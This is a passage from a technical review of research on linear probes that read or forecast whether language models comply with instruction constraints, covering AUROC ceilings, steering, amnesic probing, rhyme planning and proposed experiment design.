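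*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) provides a small test of this idea in robot-control models. It measured how accurately a probe could read the target of an instruction from a model's activations at the first video frame, then had the model attempt each of 36 instructions 20 times. In the base model, instructions whose targets the probe read more accurately tended to succeed more often, with a Spearman correlation of 0.32. This statistic compares two rankings and is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.59, so the base model alone doesn't establish a link. A joint analysis added a version with extra instruction training and allowed for the difference between the models. It found that a higher probe score went with a higher chance of success. The relation looks real but weak, and it comes from models that move objects rather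 than write text.

### Matching a rule to a case

To judge compliance, a detector has to combine the rule with the scenario it applies to. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests this on activation probes and on guard models, which screen text for policy violations. It crosses rules with scenarios in groups of four cases and counts a group as correct only if the detector judges all four correctly. Random guessing would get 6.25% of groups right. This design makes the test much harder to pass by using only the rule or only the scenario, because each rule appears with different scenarios and each scenario with different rules.

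The researchers trained new probes directly on the crossed data to give them the best chance of success. The strongest, on Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.670 and got all four cases right in 11.0% of groups. The researchers conclude that one of the probe directions they audited is better understood as a measure of broad violation risk than of whether a specific rule was violated. A language model used as a judge did far better when it could reason step by step before its verdict. It had an AUROC of 0.849 and got all four cases right in 74.4% of groups (confidence interval 58.9% to 85.4%), although that test covered only 40 groups. The rule and the scenario therefore contained enough information to settle most cases, but the probes recovered little of it from a single pass through the model.

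*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* also describes an earlier experiment that removed the violated rule from the policy. Without the rule there is no violation, so a guard model that had flagged the text should now pass it. Two guard models changed their verdict to "safe" only 64% and 36% of the time. One could test a constraint probe similarly by deleting "Do not use the words resume, software, engineer" from the prompt and checking whether the probe still predicts failure for the resume.

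These results concern judging a case against a rule. Forecasting failure might be easier, since a probe can use anything in the prompt that makes failure likely. The best evidence that such forecasts can go beyond a coarse category comes from mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares its probes with a TF-IDF classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in a prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the highest-scoring token chosen at each step, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 across three collections of problems, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for prompt length. Because the AUROC is averaged over collections, a probe gains little from recognizing that one collection is harder than another.

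The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt length alone was a better predictor than the linear probe (0.73 versus 0.68). For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, even though the model solved more problems. A linear probe seems less able to predict the outcome in advance when the model reasons more after the prompt.

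The same paper separates general difficulty from difficulty for one model, using about 4,000 competition problems that secondary school students had attempted. Linear probes predicted how hard students found a problem with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. TF-IDF reached a correlation of 0.25 to 0.47 on the model's success rate, so the probes detected something beyond the words of the question.

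A TF-IDF classifier would be a strong baseline for constraints too. It could identify the constraint type from recurring phrases in the instruction and learn that the model tends to succeed at certain tasks, such as writing haikus. A forecasting probe that beat it within a single constraint type would have detected more than the kind of request.

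## Is the signal there before the first word of the answer?

The two main studies of constraints seem to disagree on whether the signal is present before the answer begins. Heo and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 at the end of the prompt. Rocchetti and Ferrara measured their probes' accuracy from the end of the prompt to the end of the answer and found almost no signal at the start. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 on the formatting tokens between the prompt and the answer, jumped once the answer began, held at 0.85 to 0.95 throughout it, and peaked at the token that marks its end. They conclude that models monitor constraints as they write and do little planning beforehand.

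Neither the position nor the choice of model explains the difference. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* probes the same kind of formatting token and predicts success at mathematics well above chance. Ashok and May used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, as Rocchetti and Ferrara did. On ARC, a set of science questions, their forecasting probe predicted the model's eventual choice 88% of the time.

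### One prompt, two answers

The labels probably do explain it. Heo and colleagues recorded whether the model's own answer complied. Rocchetti and Ferrara attached supplied answers to their prompts, so the same prompt comes with some texts that comply and others that fail. Take two example sentences from their paper, placed after a request for a sentence of four words, and suppose that a forecasting probe gives the prompt a score of 0.65:

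| | "The sky is blue." | "I love music." |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Complies | Fails |
| Activation at the end of the prompt | h | h |
| Probe's score | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Prediction | "Will comply" (right) | "Will comply" (wrong) |

An activation at the end of the prompt can't depend on anything that comes later, so it is the same in both columns. Any probe must therefore give both cases the same score, so it gets one right and one wrong, for an accuracy of 50% on the pair. Its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores tie. The activations first differ at the first word of the answer, "The" or "I", which is where the accuracy Rocchetti and Ferrara report starts to rise.

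Rocchetti and Ferrara used few distinct prompts. They combined five templates with the versions of each constraint, which gives 100 prompts for word count and only ten for sentiment. Before the answer begins, a probe could learn at most what share of the texts after each prompt comply. Because they used equal numbers of passes and failures, even that share would be of little help in predicting compliance.

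This explanation is an inference from their paper's data appendix, and they don't report testing it. If it is right, the chance-level result isn't evidence against planning. Llama could have planned a perfect four-word sentence by the end of the prompt, and the probe would still have scored 0.5, because the label depends on which text the researchers attached. The result doesn't support Heo and colleagues either, and a type-only baseline could match their scores.

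The evidence for monitoring is also weaker than it seems, because the models read finished texts in a single pass. The high accuracy shows that activations reflect a match between a prompt and a text, not that a model checks its own writing. For some constraints, high accuracy early in the text would be surprising. If a prompt asks for five words and the text has 20, the first two words haven't broken the rule yet. A probe that classifies the text as a failure at that point must be predicting its length from the opening or using some accidental difference between the texts.

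### The dip in the middle of the answer

The studies differ again on what happens during the answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara's accuracy stays high throughout, while Heo and colleagues' AUROCs fall to about 0.55 halfway through. The AUROCs at that midpoint are low at every layer Heo and colleagues tried, ranging from 0.49 to 0.58.

The low scores at the midpoint show only that a linear probe can't read the outcome from that one token. The model hasn't lost the information, because while it writes the middle of a resume, it can still draw on the activations at the end of the prompt, which haven't changed.

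That token is a different word in almost every answer, perhaps "of" in a resume and "evening" in a haiku, while the end of the prompt is normally the same formatting marker every time. If activations in the middle of an answer mostly carry information about the current word and the next one, as Heo and colleagues suggest, their probes had to learn to ignore that information from only about 350 examples. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the average scores of complying and failing answers are 1.05 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.55 means they are 0.18 apart. Variation between words would therefore have to make the scores about six times as spread out to explain the whole fall.

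Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found a similar dip when they predicted which animal a model would introduce into a story and whether it would answer a medical question correctly. Accuracy was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and recovered toward the end. They interpret this as the model first outlining its answer, then focusing on individual words, and finally having enough context to make the outcome clear. But they applied probes trained at the end of the prompt to every later position, so part of the dip may occur because the activations are laid out differently at those positions.

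The dip in Heo and colleagues' results could also arise because their probes mainly detect which constraint the prompt contains. Scores would then fall wherever the constraint type is hard to detect, which is likely at an arbitrary word in the middle of an answer.

Rocchetti and Ferrara may have avoided a dip because the failures in their data are more blatant. A 20-word sentence after a request for five words is a worse mismatch than a resume that contains one forbidden word. They also trained on tokens from the body of the text, whereas Heo and colleagues used a single token from each answer.

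### How good can a forecast be?

Heo and colleagues generated responses without random sampling, so a perfect forecast of compliance was possible in principle. When a model samples its tokens at random, even a forecaster that knows each prompt's exact chance of compliance will make mistakes.

Take 1,000 prompts with one sampled answer each. Half of the prompts lead to a complying answer 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. A perfect forecaster gives the first half a score of 0.9 and the second half a score of 0.1. There will be about 500 complying answers, 450 of them from the first half, and about 500 failing answers, 450 of them from the second half. Now pick one complying and one failing answer at random:

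- The complying answer has the higher score with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- It has the lower score with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- The scores tie in the remaining 0.18 of cases, which count as half.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. With rates of 70% and 30%, it is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. No probe can exceed these values on average, whatever the model's activations contain.

| Chance of compliance across prompts | Best possible AUROC |
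|---|---|
| Half at 100%, half at 0% | 1.00 |
| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 0.90 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| Half at 100%, half at 90% | 0.76 |
| Half at 70%, half at 30% | 0.70 |
| All at 50% | 0.50 |

An AUROC of 0.70 can therefore come from a mediocre probe or a perfect one, depending on how random the outcomes are. The fourth row resembles a strong model that complies 95% of the time overall, where even a perfect forecaster reaches only 0.76. Rocchetti and Ferrara create the situation in the last row artificially by supplying the answers.

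Finding the ceiling for a real model requires sampling several answers to each prompt. Dong and colleagues, who also avoided random sampling, suggest averaging the label over about ten answers or training the probe to predict the whole distribution of labels, but they leave both to future work. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did estimate success rates, using 50 answers per problem for its smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. With only five answers, a problem that the model solves 70% of the time will appear to have a 100% success rate about one time in six.

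The same paper also scored the most common answer from five attempts. Voting makes outcomes less random. If an answer needs three votes out of five, a success rate of 70% per attempt becomes 84%, and the ceiling in the 70/30 example rises from 0.70 to 0.84. The paper reports that single answers generated without randomness are generally easier to forecast than votes, but the difference is clear for only one of its three models (0.84 versus 0.76). There is almost no difference for the second, and the vote was much easier to forecast for the third (0.85 versus 0.68). Voting isn't an option for most constraints because the attempts will rarely match, as with five versions of a resume.

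### Forecasts when the model reasons first

The linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B did worse at high reasoning effort, possibly because longer reasoning puts more text between the prompt and the outcome. At high effort, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* suggests, based on this gap, that the signal is still there but has become harder for a linear probe to read.

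The evidence for that recovery is thin. The paper averages the AUROC over three collections of problems, one of which has only 30 test problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so that collection's AUROC depends on how the probe ranks the two failures. If the three collections count equally, moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the average by 0.17, more than the gap between the two probes. On a different, much larger set of problems, the network predicted success rates less well than the linear probe at high effort, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

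Reasoning also makes "before the answer" ambiguous. A model that reasons about a resume may draft it and search the draft for forbidden words before the visible answer begins. A probe at the end of that reasoning could use far more information than one at the end of the prompt, but it would partly be a checking probe.

Much of an early signal can come from the wording of the request, as results on programming problems show. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a linear probe predicted whether at least one of five attempts would solve a problem with an AUROC of 0.91. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt reached 0.86. On a DeepSeek model, the word-frequency classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.83 versus 0.81).

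### Predicting an answer and planning it

Dong and colleagues make the broadest claim that models plan their answers. They trained small neural networks on activations at the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the answer, including its length, the number of steps in a solution and the animal in a story. They left out anything the first token would reveal. In one example, the model continues a story about a car by describing its drive down the highway before introducing a parrot.

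The networks beat random guessing on all six properties, and still beat it on collections of prompts they had not seen in training. Within each model family, their predictions were better for larger models. They also predicted an answer's length much better than the models themselves did when Dong and colleagues asked for an estimate. Agarwal found the opposite with recipes, where the model's own reports were more accurate than any probe.

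Dong and colleagues treat any successful prediction of this kind as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model can be predictable without planning. If a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs only the previous number to continue. Similarly, a story set at a pond makes a frog likely to appear whether or not the model has already chosen one.

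Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter definition. A model plans if it has a representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to write that word later (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning).

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and this representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" even without that representation, so only the first condition holds.

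For the constraint "include the word career", a plan in this sense would make the model write "career" and shape the sentence so that the word fits. A ban on "software" gives the model no word to work toward. The model breaks the ban by writing "software" where the word comes naturally, which anyone could predict from a request for a software engineer's resume. A forecast of failure can therefore be accurate even if the model has planned nothing.

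Their simplest test of planning uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They looked for features, which are units in a substitute network that imitates part of the model. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept. Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying such features often corrected models that had chosen wrongly. This is good causal evidence of planning, but only one word ahead.

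### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is closer to an instruction constraint, because a couplet restricts the last word of a line that the model hasn't started, and we can check whether that word rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

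Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A forecasting probe reads the model's activations at this same point. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed those features and injected one for "green". This changed the model's prediction for the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit", so the features met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

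They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes. The experiment shows that a language model can plan a word to meet a formal constraint, but not how often it does.

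Later work on open models has produced mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that simpler steering methods could change the coming rhyme in many models. Steering Gemma 2 9B toward words that rhyme with "light" is likely to change earlier words in the line too. To measure this backward planning, the researchers removed the line's last word and the context that had set the rhyme, then had the model fill in the last word again. If it still chose a word with the right rhyme, the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

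*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the signal emerged as models got larger. The paper calls these activations "planning-compatible", which is suitably cautious because a probe can't show whether the model uses the signal.

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) found less planning when they looked for causal evidence of it. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and their features represented the required sound and when the line was about to end. But even these models seldom planned far ahead. Evidently a model can satisfy a constraint on the last word by choosing that word only when it reaches the end of the line.

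Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to extend the Claude result to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions changed the rhyme almost exclusively at the last token before the rhyming word, and those at the line break didn't change it. When the models wrote a whole line after an intervention at the line break, the injected word usually came out first. It opened 703 of 720 lines in one set, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

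The features may have caused this result, since Jacopin selected them for directly promoting particular words. A further test did not use them. It replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, although the test could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not as refuting it.

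The four models Heo and colleagues tested have at most 13 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 models of that size seldom plan a rhyme far ahead. If the forecasting probes detect anything beyond the constraint type, it is therefore more likely to be a feature of the prompt that makes failure predictable than a plan for the answer. Hanna and Ameisen find more signs of planning in larger models, as does *Where's the Plan?*, so this could change with scale.

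## Does the model use what the probe reads, and would that be understanding?

Lindsey and colleagues had good grounds for saying that Claude planned "rabbit", because changing the features for that word changed the line the model wrote. An AUROC doesn't provide grounds of this kind. It supports only the weakest of three claims that one could make about a ban on the word "software":

1. A probe can decode from the activations whether the answer will contain "software".
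2. The model uses this information when it chooses its words.
3. The model understands what the ban requires.

Heo and colleagues' definition of "knowing internally" covers only decoding, although the phrase suggests more, as descriptions of probe results often do. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the preprint of Belinkov's review, notes that researchers have taken good probe scores to show that the activations are of high quality, or that the information in them is readable or easy to extract. None of these implies that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

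### Adding the probe direction

Heo and colleagues ran such a test with steering, which means adding a vector to activations while the model writes. If w is the probe direction and α sets the strength, the altered activation is

h′ = h + αw.

If the model uses the information along the probe direction w, moving its activations toward the complying side should produce more complying answers. Doing this raised the success rates of the four models slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59, from 0.61 to 0.65, from 0.58 to 0.64 and from 0.71 to 0.74. Moving the activations in random directions lowered the success rates, so the gains depended on the direction. Heo and colleagues also report that steering along w didn't make the answers worse.

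With about 500 prompts per model, these gains amount to roughly 10, 20, 30 and 15 more compliant answers. The smallest could easily be noise. If steering turned 30 failures into passes and 20 passes into failures, the net gain would be 10 and a sign test would give p = 0.20. The largest is harder to dismiss as noise, since 60 failures turned into passes and 30 passes turned into failures would give p = 0.002.

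Heo and colleagues measured the gains on the same prompts they used to train the direction. This is less of a problem than it would be for an AUROC, because a single vector can't store a separate correction for each of 500 prompts. But the vector may suit these tasks and constraint types better than others, and the leave-one-type-out results give little reason to expect it to help with a new type.

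The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Heo and colleagues added the vector at the last layer, after which the model does little more than turn the activation into scores for the next token. Let u(v) be the vector that the model uses to score token v. Apart from a final rescaling of the activation, the score after steering is

u(v)·(h + αw) = u(v)·h + α u(v)·w.

The last term is the same for every prompt and every position in the answer, so steering at the last layer acts much like a fixed bias on word choice. Suppose the model gives "software" a score of 5.0 and "payment" a score of 4.6, and the bias is −0.3 for "software" and +0.3 for "payment". The new scores are 4.7 and 4.9, so the model writes "payment" and satisfies the ban on "software". The same bias would also make the model less likely to write "software" in a resume that has to include it.

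A fixed bias can raise the average success rate without affecting anything that resembles a compliance check. For example, raising the score of the opening square bracket would produce more placeholders. The result also depends on when researchers add the vector. Adding it at every step biases every token, while adding it only at the end of the prompt directly affects only the first token of the answer, and the rest changes only if that token does.

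The last layer was also a poor place to test the forecasting signal, since the probes had done better at the early layer. Steering at the early layer would be more informative, because the later layers could process the altered signal.

### Adding the request itself

Steering has produced larger effects with vectors that encode what the prompt asks for. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, paired plain requests, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with versions that also asked for valid JSON. They subtracted the activation at the end of the plain prompt from the activation at the end of the longer one, averaged the differences over many pairs, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this vector u. For format constraints, they steered by adding c·u to an activation h, where

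c = z̄ − h·u

and z̄ is the average of h·u over prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ = 7 and a new prompt without the instruction has h·u = 2, then c = 5, which brings the activation up to the level that the instruction normally produces.

They tested Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, adding the vector at one layer and at every token. Without a written instruction, the models met format constraints about 10% of the time by accident, for example by writing a sentence with no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped only two of the four models. The effect may be smaller partly because the formula adds less when the prompt already contains the instruction. If h·u is already 6.8, for example, only 0.2 is left to add.

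Many of these vectors entered the model well before its last layer, such as at layer 18 for JSON and layer 16 for German. The gains are therefore better evidence than Heo and colleagues' results that later layers respond to the added information. But that information represents the request rather than a forecast of success, because the vector is calculated from prompts with and without an instruction, regardless of whether the model then followed it.

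A vector computed from an instruction can make a model less likely to follow it. When Stolfo and colleagues computed vectors for instructions to avoid a word, the vectors raised the banned word's score, so adding them made the model more likely to use it. They instead computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which significantly reduced how often the word appeared. In one case, Phi-3 or Gemma had ignored a ban on "step" and written "By following these steps", while the steered answer referred to "this comprehensive guide".

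A model could thus represent a ban strongly and be more likely to break it as a result. If so, a forecasting probe might predict failure from how strongly the activation favours the banned word. The same direction would predict success when the word is required, which would fit the reversed rankings in some of Heo and colleagues' tests on new constraint types. This is an inference from the steering results and needs a direct test.

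Stolfo and colleagues also steered length, using a vector for brevity. As they increased its weight from 0 to 20 and then 40, a film plot written by Phi-3 shrank from 324 words to 81 and then 23. Heo and colleagues' gains may therefore have come from shorter answers, if their probe direction had picked up length. If each token again has a 0.5% chance of completing a forbidden word, cutting an answer from 300 tokens to 250 would raise compliance with the ban from 22% to 29%. Successful steering therefore doesn't rule out that the probe detects a side cue such as length, because some side cues affect compliance.

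### Fifteen features for one instruction

*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) broke the request into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For the smaller of the paper's two Gemma models, the dictionary had about 65,000 entries, called features. The researchers phrased each instruction in six ways, some in other languages, and compared 800 pairs of prompts with and without it. They ranked the features by how often the instruction switched them on, then added the top 15 at the last layer, each at its usual strength.

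He et al. report full compliance in more than 30% of outputs across translation, summarization and keyword tasks, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. In a closer test of French translation on the smaller Gemma model, the rate was only 23%. Using a single feature never worked, even when that feature responds strongly to text about translation. Results on French translation were best with 15 features and declined as the number approached 30. He et al. conclude that the model represents an instruction through several concepts rather than one.

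On a looser measure, steering did nearly as well as a written instruction, but this measure accepts outputs that show only that the model has recognized the task. One passing output announced a French translation and then continued in English. A bias toward certain words would produce this behavior, and the tokens that one of the leading features promotes most are "French" and "France".

When the intervention was moved one layer earlier, loose accuracy on French translation fell from 0.64 to 0.33, and at still earlier layers the model tended to repeat itself. He et al. take this as evidence that the last layer is critical to following instructions. An effect on word choice would explain these results equally well, because features at the last layer influence the next token most directly.

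### Signals that are present but too weak

A model can encode an instruction and still act against it. The robot study *Beyond Linear Decodability* found a link between probe accuracy and success, but notes that this doesn't establish causation. To test for causation, it changed the activations of OpenWAM, a robot-control model that tended to repeat the task it had learned in training regardless of the new instruction.

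The paper proposes that two signals compete in such a model. Let A be the object that the instruction names and B the object that the model habitually picks up. For each object, the activation contains information about its appearance. Habit adds a component P to the activation at B, and the instruction adds a component I at whichever object it names. To isolate I, one can show the model the same scene with two instructions:

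I = (activation at A when the instruction names A) − (activation at A when it names B).

Everything else about A is the same in both cases, so the difference between them leaves only the instruction component. The paper averages this difference with the equivalent one at B. It then multiplies I by 32 and adds it back at A.

On tasks that involved picking up an object, this raised OpenWAM's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% without any training. Redirecting the component associated with habit from B to A raised it to 50.8%. The model had therefore encoded the right target in a form that could guide its actions, but habit had outweighed it. The paper acknowledges that a factor as large as 32 may push activations beyond their normal range.

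The researchers also trained the model to make the target easier for a linear classifier to read, then discarded the classifier. Success across the whole benchmark rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. At one layer, the average instruction component grew from 3.4 to 14.1 in length while keeping nearly the same direction, and the component associated with habit shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9. Making information easier to decode can make it more influential, at least when training can also adjust the rest of the model.

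Something similar may happen when a model is told to write a software engineer's resume without the word "software". The subject makes the word more likely, and the ban makes it less likely. A probe that detects only the ban would miss the subject's effect, so it could detect the instruction perfectly and still predict compliance badly. Text models may not work this way, though, since a robot choosing between two objects makes a much simpler decision.

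Another difficulty with language models is that an instruction's influence can depend on several layers at once. *Patches of Nonlinearity* studied short-answer tasks in OLMo-2 models, such as giving the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. A linear probe identified the task from the instruction representations more than 98% of the time. To test the influence of these representations, the researchers replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied in activations from the end of the real instruction. They measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

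Copying activations from two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each alone. For example, layers 3 and 7 might each improve the answer's score by 0.05 on their own but by 0.40 together. A researcher who tested either layer alone would conclude that the instruction representation hardly matters. The paper calls this effect superadditive, and it means a linear probe can read information that the model uses non-linearly.

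The probe worked just as well on base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The researchers argue that base models can already tell the instructions apart, and that this training adds the ability to select the right processing for each task. If they are right, a probe can decode information that the model cannot yet fully use.

### Removing the information

Steering tests sufficiency, which is whether a change along some direction is enough to change the answer. Testing necessity, which is whether the model normally relies on that direction, requires removing the information, and the two tests can disagree.

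Suppose an activation has two independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only the first affects compliance. A probe has learned the direction w = (0.2, 0.98), which lies almost entirely along the second. Adding 10w to steer the model is a large enough push to raise the first entry by two standard deviations, which could change many answers. Removing w typically changes the first entry by only about 0.2, which shows that the model barely depends on w.

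Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing as a test of necessity. They remove a property with INLP, then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure its output. Here are three of their results for BERT, which predicted the words in the input with 94% accuracy before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
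|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |

Removing information about part of speech did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so BERT appears to rely on that information at that point. Removing information about phrase starts did no damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal (Spearman correlation of about 0.09), though six properties are too few for a precise estimate.

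Elazar and colleagues also tested whether they had removed other information correlated with the property. They gave the model back the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained the layers after the removal. Accuracy recovered to 97%, so the labels could make up for what was lost. For grammatical relations, where they had removed 738 directions, accuracy recovered to only 74%, which suggests that the removal had also taken out much other information.

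Removing information may have no effect even if the model used it earlier. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the point of removal. Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect was small, but there was none when the word was visible.

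For a compliance probe, the equivalent experiment is to remove the information the probe reads, let the model write its answers and run the checker. The overall success rate could stay the same even if many outcomes changed, for example if removal turned 40 failures into passes and 40 passes into failures. Researchers therefore have to compare outcomes prompt by prompt and, as a baseline, count how many change when they remove random directions instead.

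A probe might predict failures reliably even if removing its direction from the model's activations wouldn't change the answers. Suppose a request for a long manual leads both to a high value along the probe direction and, separately, to the use of a forbidden word. The probe would correctly predict failure, but removing the direction wouldn't shorten the manual or make the word less likely. Heo and colleagues' steering experiment adds the direction rather than removing it, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which the model relies on the signal.

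### When does an activation represent a ban?

Philosophers ask a related question about when an activation represents a property, which requires more than a correlation between the two. In 2023 Harding proposed that an activation represents a property if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the model uses this information to perform a task, and the activation can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria.

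A "forbidden word" probe might detect either of two properties, and the evidence differs between them:

| Criterion | The prompt bans "software" | The answer will contain "software" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Good evidence, since linear classifiers easily detect instructions | Weak evidence, since the forecasting probes don't beat the type-only baseline |
| Use | Some evidence, since steering with word vectors changes how often a word appears | Little evidence, since the gains were small and came from the last layer |
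| Possible misrepresentation | The model wrongly treats "software" as banned and avoids it | The model wrongly registers that it will comply and acts on that |

The criterion of misrepresentation requires the model's own state to be mistaken, which is easy to confuse with an error by the probe. A probe with an AUROC of 0.77 gets many cases wrong, but this could be because it reads the activations badly. Suppose a prompt bans "hardware" and mentions "software" in passing. If the activation matches the usual pattern for a ban on "software", and the model then awkwardly avoids "software" in its answer, there is a good case that the model has misrepresented the ban, because an error by the probe wouldn't explain the avoidance.

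It is harder to find such a case for a forecast, because the model has few chances to act on one in an ordinary answer. A model that reasons before answering might offer a better test. If it skipped a final check of its draft whenever its activations indicated that the draft would comply, and sometimes skipped the check on a draft that did not comply, the forecast would affect the model's behaviour and could be wrong when it did.

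*Representation in large language models* argues against including misrepresentation among the criteria. Harding includes it because she thinks representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper responds that neither explains anything alone. The robot experiments support this view, because OpenWAM could encode the right target and still pick up the wrong object. Its failure came from a competing habit and did not require it to misrepresent the instruction.

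The paper also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. For example, under a strict reading of the use criterion, BERT's information about phrase boundaries could count as a representation when the model predicts a hidden word but not when the word is visible. For constraint probes, though, we often want a narrow claim, for instance that the model uses its encoding of a ban while writing resumes, and an experiment can test that.

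### From representation to understanding

Meeting these three criteria would not settle whether the model understands the ban. A short program that searches each draft for words on a banned list and deletes any it finds arguably meets them too. Its memory carries information about whether "software" has appeared, it uses that information, and a misspelling such as "softwear" can lead it to record the wrong result. Yet few people would say that the program understands the instruction.

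Understanding arguably requires more flexibility. A model that understands the ban should treat "leave out any mention of software" much like "do not use the word software", while recognizing that the first may also exclude "programs". It should be able to explain why a draft breaks the rule and apply the same rule to a poem or a translated resume. These are mostly abilities that span many situations, so a linear probe on one activation can help explain them but can't replace tests of the model's behaviour.

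A poor probe score is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, because information that a probe can't find in one activation may become available once the model writes out a comparison of the rule and the text. The probes in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* were bad at matching rules to cases, while a language model that could reason step by step did much better on the same kind of problem.

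A developer who only wants warnings needs none of this for prediction, because a theory of representation would not make the warnings more accurate.

Whether the model uses what the probe reads matters when the developer wants to do more than predict failures, such as prevent them by pushing activations along the probe direction. If the probe detects only that the user wants a long manual, the push may do nothing, or it may produce a shorter manual that obeys the ban but omits half the instructions for the smartwatch.

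## How to test a constraint probe

The main experiments on constraint probes each have a limitation. Heo and colleagues reported no type-only baseline, Rocchetti and Ferrara used supplied answers, and Agarwal couldn't separate suppressed ingredients from irrelevant ones. A single experiment can avoid all three limitations. Bans such as "Do not use the word software" make a good test case because a program can check them and models still break them.

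### Stating the claim

A researcher should decide in advance whether the probe forecasts or checks, because supplied answers can test only a checking claim.

In both cases, the label must be whether the model complied with the constraint. A probe that detects the idea of software in the activations doesn't measure compliance. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that forbidden concepts often remain decodable when a model successfully avoids them, even if the prompt never names them. One explanation it offers is that a model must track a concept to avoid it. If so, the activations could strongly encode "software" whether or not the model complies.

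### Collecting and labelling answers

A ban on a word tests a model only if the model would otherwise have used that word. For each task, the researcher can sample 16 answers without any ban and choose a word that appears in at least a few of them. Agarwal objects that a relevance filter based on a model's own output depends on the system under test. This seems acceptable for a forecasting probe, since the question is whether this particular model obeys a ban on a word it would otherwise have used. However, two models may get different test prompts.

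The researcher then adds the ban and samples 16 more answers to estimate how often the model complies with that prompt. Rana (2026) took this approach with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and banned the obvious word. Sampling 16 answers per prompt produced 40,000 answers. Repeated sampling also indicates how well any forecast could do, because the researcher can use the compliance rate in eight of a prompt's answers to predict the rate in the other eight.

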